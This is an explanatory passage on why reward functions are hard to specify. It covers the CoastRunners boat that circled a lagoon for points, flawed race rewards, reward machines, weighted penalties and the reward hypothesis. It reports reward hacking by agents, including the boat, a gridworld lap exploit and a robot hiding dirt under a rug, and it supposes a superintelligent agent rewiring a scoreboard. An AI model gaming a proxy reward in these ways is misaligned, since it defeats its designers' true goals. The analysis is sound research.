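# Rewarding a proxy while hoping for the true goal: why an objective such as winning a race is hard to write down

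## What happened when a boat-racing program was rewarded with points?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that grades the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers later. The method produced AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and programs that play dozens of Atari video games. People still have to choose what the number measures. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, used the points in a boat-racing game as that number, and the boat learned to collect points without finishing the race.

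A few terms make the case easier to follow. The program that acts and learns is the *agent*. Time runs in short *steps*. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a screen, and takes an action, such as pressing a key. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. After the action comes a reward, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero, and the *reward function* is the rule that produces this number. Over a run of T steps the total reward is

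R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

and training changes the policy so that R comes out higher on average. The writer Brian Christian gave much the same definition in an interview, Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*: given some scheme for assigning points, reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that maximises them.

At the start, the policy is close to random. OpenAI's 2016 announcement of its training platform *Universe* describes the usual procedure as letting agents "twitch randomly" through tens of millions of trials until they repeat the actions that happened to be rewarded. Training makes actions that raise R more frequent and actions that lower it less frequent, regardless of what the designers intended. If two policies get the same R, training doesn't favor either, even if one wins races and the other drives into a wall.

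The *true objective* is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Sometimes they can write it directly into the reward function. Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave chess and Go as examples in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2017). Playing these games well is enormously complicated, but a short script can check for checkmate, even after each of a hundred million games. In other tasks, according to a summary of his views in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), people may know what a good solution would be but not how to code it as a reward function. Designers then often reward a *proxy*, a measurable substitute that they expect to rise with the true objective.

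### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's researchers got the game through Universe, which the laboratory released on 5 December 2016. Universe let an agent use a computer roughly as a person does, by receiving the pixels on the screen and sending back key presses and mouse movements. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, announced it in his newsletter issue *OpenAI reveals its Universe, DeepMind figures out catastrophic forgetting* (Clark, 2016). He hoped it would speed up reinforcement learning as large shared datasets had sped up other parts of AI. The first release included 1,000 Flash games (small games that ran in a web browser), 100 of which had a reward function.

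Many of these Flash games displayed a running score. A neural network read the digits off the screen and passed the result to the agent as reward. OpenAI could not read a measure of success from the program's memory, as it could with Atari games, because each Flash game stored its internal state differently.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), published sixteen days after the release, Clark and Amodei described one of their experiments, which used a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most players take the goal to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives no points directly for progress around the course, and players raise their score by hitting targets along the route. The team assumed that the score would still reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so it included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark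 for measuring how well reinforcement learning systems play racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat knocked them over. It learned to turn in a wide circle, timed so that it knocked the targets over again just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and travelled the wrong way along the track. Even so, OpenAI reports that circling earned more points than the agent could have earned by completing the course normally. On average, the agent scored 20 percent higher than human players.

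In his conversation with Wiblin the following year, Amodei added that hitting a target also gives the boat a burst of turbo, so the circling made the boat faster and faster. In an ordinary race, the turbo would presumably help a player who collects targets finish sooner, which makes the team's assumption somewhat more plausible. In the lagoon, though, the extra speed only got the boat to the next target sooner.

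The post's comparison with completing the course matters more than its figure of 20 percent. If no normal lap can match the lagoon on points, an agent that maximises points has a reason to stay in the lagoon however well it can race. The 20 percent figure depends on who the human players were and what they were trying to do. Someone racing for the finish will skip a target off the best line that someone playing for points would hit, and OpenAI does not describe the sample or its instructions.

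The benchmark made the problem harder to see because it presumably measured performance with the same score that had served as the reward. A table of results would then have shown a boat that outperformed people by a fifth. Somebody had to watch what the boat was doing, so the post included a screen recording.

OpenAI's account is a short blog post rather than a full experimental paper, and it leaves out a good deal. It does not give the number of training runs, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent ended up in the lagoon every time or only once. It also omits the learning algorithm, the raw scores and the length of a run. The length matters because the boat can keep earning points by circling for as long as the run lasts, whereas a race course has an end. The post includes no second agent trained on the same game with a different reward. Clark and Amodei suggest remedies, such as learning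 from human demonstrations, but do not report testing any of them on the boat.

Later sources do little to fill these gaps. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists only OpenAI's own report of the event in its entry *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games*. The evidence is that post and what its two authors have said since. This is enough to show that an agent can earn a high score in a racing game while ignoring the race, but a single game cannot show how often this happens.

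Some details have also changed in the retelling. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, a teaching text, calls CoastRunners an Atari game. It is a web game, and the mistake may have arisen because Universe also offered a separate group of Atari games. Clark retold the story nine years later in a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). There, the three targets have become one "high-score barrel", and the boat sets itself on fire *so that* it can run over the barrel again. The second change is small but alters the explanation, because in the original post the boat earns its points *despite* the fires, which are a by-product of a style of driving that happens to score well.

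### What went wrong, and what did not

The learning algorithm did its task, which was to find a policy with a high total reward. The policy it found outscored both the human average and any normal completion of the course. Amodei told Wiblin that nobody should be surprised by the circling, because it is "the correct solution" to the problem of getting the most points. The post establishes only that circling outscores racing, however, and an even higher-scoring strategy may exist. A stronger learning algorithm would not have helped the team, since it would probably have found the lagoon sooner.

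The agent pursued the only goal the team had given it, but descriptions of the case often suggest otherwise, partly because of OpenAI's own wording. OpenAI's post opens by saying that reinforcement learning algorithms can break in surprising ways, and goes on to describe an agent that subverts its environment by putting reward ahead of "other measures of success". The agent had no other measures of success. The researchers wanted it to finish the race, but no part of the reward function referred to finishing. The AI Incident Database shows the same confusion within one entry. One classification correctly files the case under "Specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match its designers' true intentions. Another, which a machine assigned, files it under AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, which wrongly suggests that the boat had a goal the team hadn't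 supplied.

The score was also correct, as far as anyone has reported. The CoastRunners agent hit real targets, which the game makes reappear, and the game awarded the usual points for each hit. In other cases, reward can go wrong through a faulty or corrupted count. Christian gave an example in his interview with Wiblin and Harris: if a basketball-playing agent is rewarded for a high score, a reasonably intelligent one will get good at basketball, while a superintelligent one might rewire the scoreboard to display 9,999, a number that no longer records baskets. The post on CoastRunners mentions no fault in the network that read the digits off the screen, and an accurate count explains why the boat timed its circles to the return of the targets, which a reading error would not.

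That leaves the choice of the score as the reward. In the Wiblin interview, Amodei said of the game's points that "you can't change this". That was true of how CoastRunners awards points, which the game's makers had programmed. But the researchers decided that those points should stand for racing well, which the makers had never promised. A human player sees a race course and rival boats, knows what a race is, and mostly heads for the finish regardless of the scoring rules. A loose measure of racing was good enough for players who already knew what to do, but the agent knew nothing about races and had only the score.

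DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, locates the error slightly differently. It describes the points as a *shaping* reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance, and explains that this extra reward changed which policy was best. This is a reasonable description of the game's design, since a row of targets along the route does draw a player round the course. But it can mislead readers about the experiment, because it suggests that a designer added points to an existing reward for finishing. In Amodei's account, hitting targets was the only way to get any points, so the agent had no reward for finishing to weigh against them.

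The flaw is easy to see in hindsight, since the targets come back and finishing the race earns no points. But in the same interview with Wiblin, Amodei drew a more pessimistic lesson. He called the mapping from a reward function to the behaviour it produces "very twisted". A small change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour, and people can be wrong about what a reward function means even when they think they understand it. In CoastRunners the outcome depended on where three targets stood and how quickly they came back, neither of which can be inferred from the rule that hitting targets earns points.

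Clark remembers Amodei saying "I love this boat" at the time, because it explained the safety problem. Clark now argues that a language model is in the same position when its training reward merely correlates with being helpful. He offers this as an analogy, and the boat isn't evidence about language models, but in both cases a measurable quantity stands in for something that nobody has managed to write down.

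Clark and Amodei wrote in OpenAI's 2016 post that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do, so designers frequently use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. They said this often works well but sometimes leads to actions that are unwanted or even dangerous, and they did not tell designers to give up proxies. Two weeks earlier, the announcement of Universe had reported that reinforcement learning "worked" on several racing Flash games, without defining the word. Judged by score alone, the boat in the lagoon would also have counted as a success.

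## What would a reward for winning the race have to say?

The obvious fix for CoastRunners is to reward winning the race instead of hitting targets. A made-up race with round numbers makes it easier to see how that reward would work out.

An agent steers one of eight boats in a race, and its designer wants that boat to win. The race is three laps of a course with four gates, starting and finishing at gate 4. A boat that follows the course takes ten seconds to reach each gate, so it passes twelve gates and finishes after 120 seconds. A boat's run ends when it finishes, when it crashes, or after 300 seconds, and each step lasts one second. Fifteen targets along the course give 10 points each, once, for a total of 150. A lagoon off the course holds three more 10-point targets that return every 15 seconds, so a boat circling there scores 30 points a circuit and up to 600 points in 300 seconds.

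### Attempts at a race reward

The most literal attempt gives a reward only at the end of the run, based on final place, say 8 for first, 7 for second and so on down to 1 for eighth. But place is relative, so a boat can improve it either by going faster or by slowing the others down. A boat that rams all seven rivals out of the race can take 290 seconds over its three laps and still get 8. The rule also doesn't settle which boat is seventh if two wreck each other, or whether all eight came first if they drift until the clock runs out.

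Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had to settle such questions for racing drones. When a collision ends the run for both drones, they rank the two by how many gates each had passed just before the impact and how close each was to the next gate. They also subtract a penalty for hitting another drone, and the penalty grows with speed. Both rules are sensible, but neither follows from the words "win the race".

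Some designers state their goal in one line but reward something else. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) gives the objective as finishing ahead of the opponent, but rejects a reward only for winning because it arrives too rarely and makes training unstable. It instead combines a reward at every step with a bonus for winning, which together favour both winning and a bigger gap to the opponent. These goals are similar, as the paper says, but not identical. To widen the gap, a driver who is already ahead can take risks that a driver who only wants to win would avoid.

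A second attempt gives a reward of 1 for each lap, counted whenever the boat crosses the finish line. It ignores speed and rank, so a boat that finishes last after 290 seconds gets the same total of 3 as the winner. Worse, a boat that moves back and forth over the line may be credited with a lap every few seconds without going around the course.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a version of this fault small enough to check by hand. A boat moves one cell at a time around a square track of eight cells, four of which carry an arrow pointing clockwise. Entering an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow adds 3 to the reward, and every step subtracts 1, so a full lap gives 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. A boat can also step backwards off an arrow cell and then on again, which gives 3 − 2 = 1 in two steps, or 4 in eight steps. Both boats receive +2 and −1 in turn for as long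 as the run lasts, so these rewards don't favour the lap over moving back and forth. Leike and colleagues evaluate the boat with a separate score, hidden from the agent, that counts clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement. The boat that moves back and forth scores about zero. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses the same grid and reports that an agent trained on the arrow reward alone finds the back-and-forth strategy by itself.

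Neither attempt rewards speed, so a third subtracts 1 for every second. A boat that finishes the race properly now gets −120, and one that sits at the start until the clock runs out gets −300, so these two are in the right order. But a boat that drives into a wall after 5 seconds gets −5, the highest total of the three. Training would also reach this result early, because an untrained boat crashes often and almost never completes three laps.

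The time penalty can stay if a crash also carries a penalty of more than 115, or if finishing earns a large enough bonus. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) rewards distance covered along the track, gives a large bonus for a completed lap, and penalizes runs that end early because the car left the track, took damage or made too little progress. The penalty for too little progress discourages the car from avoiding accidents by hardly moving.

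A fourth attempt pays 10 for each rival overtaken. A boat that leads from start to finish then earns nothing, because it never passes anyone. A boat that climbs from eighth to first earns 70. A boat that passes one rival, slows down, lets it by and passes it again, once every ten seconds, has 120 by the time the rival finishes. The natural repair is to charge 10 for each place lost. Every drop back then cancels the gain that follows it, and the total comes to

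10 × (starting place − final place).

This is final place again with a constant added, so ramming pays as well as it did before.

Geles and colleagues reward a drone at every step for its current place rather than for overtaking. The reward is proportional to (N − (rank − 1))/N, where N is the number of racers. With eight boats, that is 1 point a second for the leader and 1/8 for the boat in last place. If this were the whole reward in the invented race, the leader would cross the line at 120 seconds with 120 points and earn nothing more. If it stopped just short of the line and let the other seven through, it would keep earning at least 1/8 of a point a second for the remaining 180 seconds, adding at least 22.5 points. If the ranking left out boats that had finished, the stopped boat would soon be first again and would add close to 180 points instead. In the drone reward, this term is multiplied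 by 0.01, compared with 1.0 for progress towards the next gate, so it could only weakly encourage a drone to stop before the finish.

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) come closest in the recent literature to a plain reward for winning, in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*. They describe their two drones as rewarded only for finishing a lap before the opponent, but their formula also rewards passing gates. A drone gets 10 for passing a gate while leading, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first, minus penalties for crashing and for abrupt commands. In the invented race, leaving out the penalties, a boat that led throughout would earn 12 × 10 + 3 × 50 = 270, and a boat that followed it round would earn 12 × 5 = 60, which gives a clear incentive to win. But the boat in eighth place would also earn 60, because the rule was written for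 two racers and doesn't distinguish second place from eighth.

### Where the difficulty comes from

The designer of these faulty rewards knows that ramming isn't racing and that a lap goes all the way round, but takes such things for granted, as the human players of CoastRunners do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, traces many of them to this gap between a designer's implicit goals and the explicit reward. In its example, a cleaning robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cupboards.

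Writing the goal down more carefully helps. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest listing everything the task seems to involve and asking why each item matters, until the answers reach something wanted for its own sake. This would have ruled out the fourth attempt. Overtaking matters only because it leads to a better final place, so it doesn't belong on the list. The method helps less with ramming, which is listed only if somebody thinks of it.

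Even a complete list would be useful to the agent only if a program could measure every item on it. For a car that should minimise collisions, Shi and Knox suggest measuring peak acceleration or jerk (how suddenly the acceleration changes). A crash would produce a high reading, but so would a hard swerve that avoided one. In the invented race, a program can easily detect that two boats touched. Computing which boat was at fault is much harder, and fault matters to a designer who wants clean driving. If every contact carries the same penalty, the boat that gets rammed is penalised as much as the boat that rammed it. Outside a simulator, even measuring position takes equipment. Geles and colleagues used 42 cameras to track their drones in an indoor arena.

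Rank also complicates the reward because the same 120-second run can come first or last, depending on what the other racers do. Geles and colleagues found that opponents affect which policy is best, as well as how much reward it earns. The drones they trained alone, purely for speed, had the fastest average lap in simulation, at 4.93 seconds. When four copies of one such policy raced each other, they all chose the same line, and the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85 percent. Drones trained against varied opponents averaged 4.96 seconds but completed far more of their races.

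Across 64,000 simulated races with mixed fields, the drones trained for speed alone took first place most often, even though they also crashed most often. Geles and colleagues note that these drones may be the better choice if only first place counts, but that any scoring that rewards consistent finishing favours the second group. So a designer who wants a boat that wins races still has to decide what second place is worth and how many crashes a win can justify.

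The rule also has to give a number in situations its writers didn't foresee. In drone racing, for example, brief contact in the air doesn't always bring a drone down, and drones can't learn to recover from a bump if every collision ends the run. Geles and colleagues therefore let one in ten collisions between drones, chosen at random, pass without ending the run.

A designer may not need to foresee everything, and could instead write a rough reward, watch what the boat does and patch the rule. According to Shi and Knox, even experts commonly work this way, and it seems reasonable in a simulator, where wrecking the boat does no harm. But somebody has to watch the boat, and each patch covers only the faults that have already appeared. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, are more concerned with systems such as road traffic and power grids, where mistakes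 have serious consequences. They argue that the risks of reinforcement learning come from the way designers specify the task at the start, so judging the behaviour afterwards isn't enough.

### Why laps need memory

Counting laps raises a more technical problem, because many reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward is *Markovian*, or memoryless. Such a reward depends only on the present situation, the action and the situation that follows. When the boat crosses the finish line, its position, heading, speed and action can be exactly the same at the end of lap one as at the end of lap three. A memoryless reward computed from these quantities must then be the same both times, so it can't be given only for finishing the race.

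A reward wouldn't need memory to account for completed laps if the observation included a lap counter, like the one many racing games show on the screen. A clock wouldn't be enough, because at 120 seconds a boat racing as intended has completed three laps, but a slow one may still be on its first. Whether a reward needs memory therefore depends on what the designer has included in the observation.

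The problem can also arise within a single lap. On one of the tracks that Pasumarti and colleagues use, the drones cross one of the five gates twice per lap. Their simulation tracks which gate is due, and each drone observes the positions of that gate and the one after it.

### A reward machine for three laps

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a general way to give a reward this kind of memory. A *reward machine* is a small device that is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it receives a list of the events that have just happened, such as "the boat passed gate 2". Depending on its current state and those events, it moves to a new state or stays where it is, and it pays out a reward. If u is the current state and e the set of events, two rules define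 the machine:

next state = δᵤ(u, e)

reward = δᵣ(u, e)

The designer also has to supply a *labelling function*, a program that looks at the raw situation and reports which events have occurred.

In one of their examples, which is close to a race, an agent in an office has to visit four places, A, B, C and D, in that order. The machine has four states, one for each place the agent must reach next. It gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches D, then returns to the state for A. If the four places are gates, this machine gives a reward of 1 per lap for as long as the agent keeps going round.

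The invented race ends after three laps, so its machine needs twelve states, numbered 0 to 11 by how many gates the boat has passed in the right order, plus a final state for when the run is over. To repair the second attempt, the machine can give a reward of 1 for each completed lap.

| Gates passed in order so far | Gate that counts next | Reward for passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 or 8 | gate 1 | 0 |
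| 1, 5 or 9 | gate 2 | 0 |
| 2, 6 or 10 | gate 3 | 0 |
| 3 or 7 | gate 4 | 1 |
| 11 | gate 4 | 1, and the run ends |

Any other event leaves the machine in its current state and gives no reward. A boat that follows the course takes the machine from state 0 through state 11 to the finish and collects a total reward of 3. A boat that turns round after its first lap and shuttles over the finish line gets nothing, because the machine is in state 4 and only gate 1 advances it. A boat that skips gate 2 gets nothing for gates 3 and 4 until it has gone back through gate 2. The machine's state also distinguishes the laps, so passing gate 4 in state 3 completes the first lap, while passing it in state 11 finishes the race.

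For this to work, the agent has to observe the machine's state. Otherwise it would see identical situations followed by different rewards, with no way to learn why. Its policy must therefore choose an action based on the pair (s, u), where s is the situation on the water and u is the state of the machine. Given this pair, the reward is memoryless again, so ordinary learning methods apply, but the agent now faces twelve times as many cases.

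In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) avoid much of this extra learning by giving the learning algorithm the machine's rules. When the boat drives from gate 2 to gate 3 on its first lap, the algorithm can calculate what the same stretch would have earned in each of the other eleven states and learn from all twelve cases at once, so the boat doesn't have to learn separately for each lap how to steer between those gates.

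A reward machine has finite memory, so it can't count without limit. It can count three laps, or three hundred if it has 1,200 states. But it can't give a reward of 1 for the first lap, 2 for the second and so on for as long as the boat keeps going, because every lap would need its own states. Later work such as *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a form of memory that can grow, though a race with a fixed length doesn't need one.

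The labelling function is a more serious limit for the race. The machine above has no events for rivals, so it gives a boat in last place as much reward as the winner. A designer can add events for the boat's place at the final gate and make the last reward depend on them. Ramming can also be an event. In another of the office examples, the agent must deliver coffee without stepping on any of the decorations. If it breaks one, the machine moves to a state from which no further reward is possible. A race machine could treat a boat that rams a rival in the same way, if somebody has thought of ramming and written a program that can tell it from being rammed. The designer also has to choose the size of each reward, including how much a place is worth compared with a lap.

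## Can all the parts be added into one number?

Training needs a single number at each step, so a designer who can measure wins, collisions and speed still has to combine them. Designers commonly use a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each measurement x by a weight w and adds the results:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In the boat race, x₁ might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and x₂ might be the number of collisions, with a negative weight. The weights set an exchange rate between wins and collisions. If a win adds 100 and each collision subtracts 20, an extra win raises the total as long as it comes with fewer than five extra collisions. Multiplying both weights by ten would change the totals but not the exchange rate, so the ranking of policies would stay the same.

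To see how much depends on this rate, suppose the boat could learn any of three policies. If it races cleanly, it wins 30 percent of races and has 0.5 collisions per race on average. If it rams its rivals, it wins 60 percent and has 4 collisions. It can also stay in dock, where it never wins and never hits anything. When a collision costs c, the average totals are:

- clean racing: 0.3 × 100 − 0.5c = 30 − 0.5c
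- ramming: 0.6 × 100 − 4c = 60 − 4c
- staying in dock: 0

| Cost of a collision (c) | Clean racing | Ramming | Staying in dock | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.5 | 40 | 0 | ramming |
| 20 | 20 | −20 | 0 | clean racing |
| 80 | −10 | −260 | 0 | staying in dock |

Clean racing scores higher than ramming when 3.5c is more than 30, so the collision penalty c must be above about 8.6. It scores higher than staying in dock when 0.5c is less than 30, so c must be below 60. This range is wide, but a designer can calculate its limits only from the win and collision rates, which nobody knows before training. A penalty of 5, a twentieth of the reward for a win, is too low, but the designer may not notice until the boat turns out to be good at ramming.

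There may also be no value of c that makes clean racing the best policy. Suppose the rivals get faster, so that clean racing wins only 5 percent of races, while ramming still wins 60 percent because a wrecked boat's speed doesn't matter. Clean racing now averages 5 − 0.5c. It beats staying in dock only if c is below 10, and beats ramming only if c is above about 15.7, so no value of c does both. Clean racing is still a reasonable compromise, with more wins than staying in dock and fewer collisions than ramming. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe it as a well-known limit of weighted sums that some good compromises don't score highest under any choice of weights.

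### What published driving rewards would accept

Researchers who train self-driving cars also have to decide how heavily to penalize collisions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the penalties some of them had chosen. They gathered 19 papers, including every one on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details, and could calculate total rewards for nine.

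The first comparison was between a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone affected would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

They then calculated how safely a car would have to drive before driving scored higher than staying parked. For each reward function, they looked for the mixture of successful trips and halfway crashes that scored the same on average as not moving. Suppose a reward function gives 10 points per kilometre and subtracts 60 for a crash. A car that crashes every 6 kilometres gains 60 points and loses 60, so it does no better than a parked car. A car that crashes less often scores higher by driving. To require 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to subtract a million points per crash.

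None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for such a driver would still score higher by driving than by not driving. The estimate is rough because it multiplies the crash rate for that age group by 37 to allow for alcohol, but no plausible error would close a gap that large. One of the nine papers used a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't have to meet road standards.

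These figures describe only the rewards, and a car can learn to drive much more safely than its reward function requires, for instance because avoiding crashes also lets it travel further. The audit also added up rewards at full value, whereas training in nearly all the papers used a *discount factor*, a number below one that scales down each later step's reward. Discounting would tend to make a crash at the end of a trip count for even less.

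A high collision penalty can keep a boat from learning to race. An untrained boat might win 2 percent of its races and collide 3 times in each. With 100 points for a win and a penalty of c points per collision, it would average 2 − 3c. Unless c is below about 0.67, the boat scores better by staying in dock, and it may settle on doing that. But with c that low, a boat that has learned to steer will ram its rivals, so no fixed value of c works throughout training.

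Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but object to solving it by changing the reward function that defines the task. They suggest choosing the true penalty for a collision first, then starting training with a lower penalty and raising it to the true value as the driving improves. A car that starts with a reasonably good policy, instead of a random one, may not need the lower penalty.

Researchers behind eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues that they had adjusted their reward functions by hand, changing the weights or the parts of a weighted sum until the trained car drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way may suit only the learning algorithm and the length of training used in the trials. In the boat race, a penalty of 5 per collision could look fine while the boat was still bad at ramming, and then fail in a longer training run.

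Designers can instead base the weights on what each part is worth. Knox and colleagues propose expressing everything in money, so that the parts share a unit and need no further weighting. If the boat race had a prize of $10,000 and a collision caused $2,000 of damage, c would be 20, and the designer could calculate it without knowing any win rates. If the boat still learned to ram, then either ramming would be worth it at those prices or the designer would have left out a cost, such as injuries. Some of these costs already have official prices. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, the figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. Other costs are harder to convert into money, such as the penalties for breaking traffic laws, which include fines, lost time and perhaps prison.

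Even with the right weights, adding the parts may be the wrong way to combine them. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A reward for the proportion of the route covered gives both cars the same average, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels. The boat race has the same problem if the designer rewards distance covered, since a boat that completes one and a half laps in every race would earn as much as one that completes three laps in half the races and none in the rest.

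### A limit instead of a price

A designer can limit collisions instead of assigning them a penalty, by asking for the highest chance of winning with at most one collision per race on average. Ramming causes 4 collisions, so the limit rules it out. Of the two remaining policies, clean racing wins more often than staying in dock. The designer doesn't need to choose a value for c and can set the limit without knowing how often any policy wins. Clean racing is also the best policy under this limit against the faster rivals, where no value of c worked.

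But a limit on the average leaves room for some ramming. A boat that rammed in one race out of seven and raced cleanly in the other six would average

(6 × 0.5 + 1 × 4) / 7 = 1 collision

and would win about 34 percent of its races, compared with 30 percent for clean racing alone. It meets the limit exactly and wins more often, so training would favour the mixture if the boat could learn it. Below the limit, collisions cost nothing, so a boat that averages 0.5 has no reason to get down to 0.4. Limiting collisions in every single race would rule out the mixture, but the boat can't fully control whether a rival hits it.

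A common method for training under a collision limit still subtracts a penalty for each collision, raising the penalty while the boat is over the limit and lowering it while the boat is under. In this example the penalty would settle near 8.6, where clean racing and ramming receive the same total reward. The algorithm finds the penalty that the designer couldn't calculate in advance, but only by trying out collisions.

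A small recent experiment shows how easily a limit turns into an ordinary penalty. In Osei (2026), *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, a robot on a five-by-five grid is supposed to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, one at a time. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so it earns as much for covering dirt with a rug as for picking it up. A robot trained on this reward covered two pieces and delivered none.

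Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each covered piece, plus 1 if the robot was still carrying dirt when the run ended. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view adds either a delivery or a cost:

rise in the sensor's count = deliveries + cost

If training could keep the cost at or below some limit K, deliveries would never fall short of the rise in the sensor's count by more than K. A robot that never moved would also meet this guarantee, since all three quantities would be zero.

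Osei derives this limit but doesn't test it. The paper's "constrained" robot had a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost, which makes its reward a weighted sum again. Covering dirt now brought a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, so the robot stopped doing it and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei writes that it abandoned no dirt either, but the paper reports a cost of 1 for a run without covering, so the robot must have ended that run still carrying a piece.

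The penalty may not fully explain the two deliveries. The penalised robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote those demonstrations in the robot's training memory, and its cleaning fell back towards the level of the unpenalised robot. Both robots trained and ran on a single fixed layout.

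### Never ram, then win, then be fast

Some goals sound like a ranking: never ram, then win, then be fast. Under these *strict priorities*, also called a lexicographic ordering, a policy that rams less is always better. Wins matter only when comparing policies that ram equally often, and speed matters only when those policies also win equally often.

Finite weights can reproduce this ranking for single races. Suppose a win adds 100 points, each second under 300 adds 0.1, and ramming a rival subtracts 131. Speed then adds at most 30 points, so a fast loser can't outscore a slow winner. Winning and speed together add at most 130, so a race with ramming can't outscore one without it.

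*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses the same method to train programs that answer questions by searching for information. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 and adds a bonus of up to 0.25 for finding the right material. A fully correct answer therefore always outranks a fully wrong one, but the bonus can reverse the order of answers that are closer in quality. For example, an answer that scores 0.3 with the full bonus gets 0.55, more than one that scores 0.5 with no bonus.

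In the boat race, the points no longer enforce the ranking once chance is involved. Suppose a bolder policy rams a rival in one extra race out of a hundred and wins two extra races. It gains an average of 2 points per race from winning and loses 1.31 from ramming, so training favours it although strict priorities rule it out. A penalty of 1,000 would reverse this result, but the bolder policy would score higher again if it rammed in only one extra race out of 100,000, since the average loss would then be 0.01. Whatever the penalty, the extra wins outweigh it if the chance of ramming is small enough.

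This may matter less than it seems, because a strict priority on not ramming would keep the boat in dock. Racing against seven rivals always carries some risk of ramming one, and under a strict priority no number of wins could make up for that risk. A designer who says "never ram" probably means that ramming should be very rare, which a large penalty or a low limit can express.

### What a single reward can and can't express

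The *reward hypothesis*, put forward by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a designer's preferences for this to hold. They start from preferences between histories, meaning full records of what happened and what the agent did, and between gambles over histories. They then state five conditions:

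- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: a designer who prefers A to B still does so when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
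- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same step to the start of two histories scales the difference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the preference but not reverse it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice supplies the first four. Together they guarantee that each history has a value, and that the designer prefers whichever gamble has the higher average value. But a reward based on these values might depend on everything that had happened so far. Temporal γ-indifference makes it possible to calculate the value one step at a time:

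value(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × value(the rest)

Here r is a memoryless reward, and γ is a discount factor that may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions.

The limit on collisions breaks independence. It allows clean racing and forbids ramming, so the designer prefers the former. Suppose the boat stays in dock for four races out of five. If it races cleanly in the fifth, it wins 6 percent of all races with 0.1 collisions on average. If it rams in the fifth, it wins 12 percent with 0.8 collisions. Both policies meet the limit, so the designer now has to prefer ramming. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. A designer who dislikes this result might conclude that they didn't want an average limit.

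Strict priorities violate continuity. A clean win is better than a clean loss, which is better than ramming. Continuity requires some gamble between a clean win and ramming to be exactly as good as a clean loss. Under strict priorities, any chance of ramming makes the gamble worse than a clean loss, and removing that chance leaves a certain clean win, which is better than a clean loss.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks can't be expressed by any memoryless reward. In one counterexample, an agent chooses between the same two actions in each of two situations, and should take a different action in each. For the boat, this could be a loop with two buoys, A and B, each of which it can pass on the left or the right. The designer wants it to pass one buoy on the left and the other on the right, and doesn't mind which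 is which.

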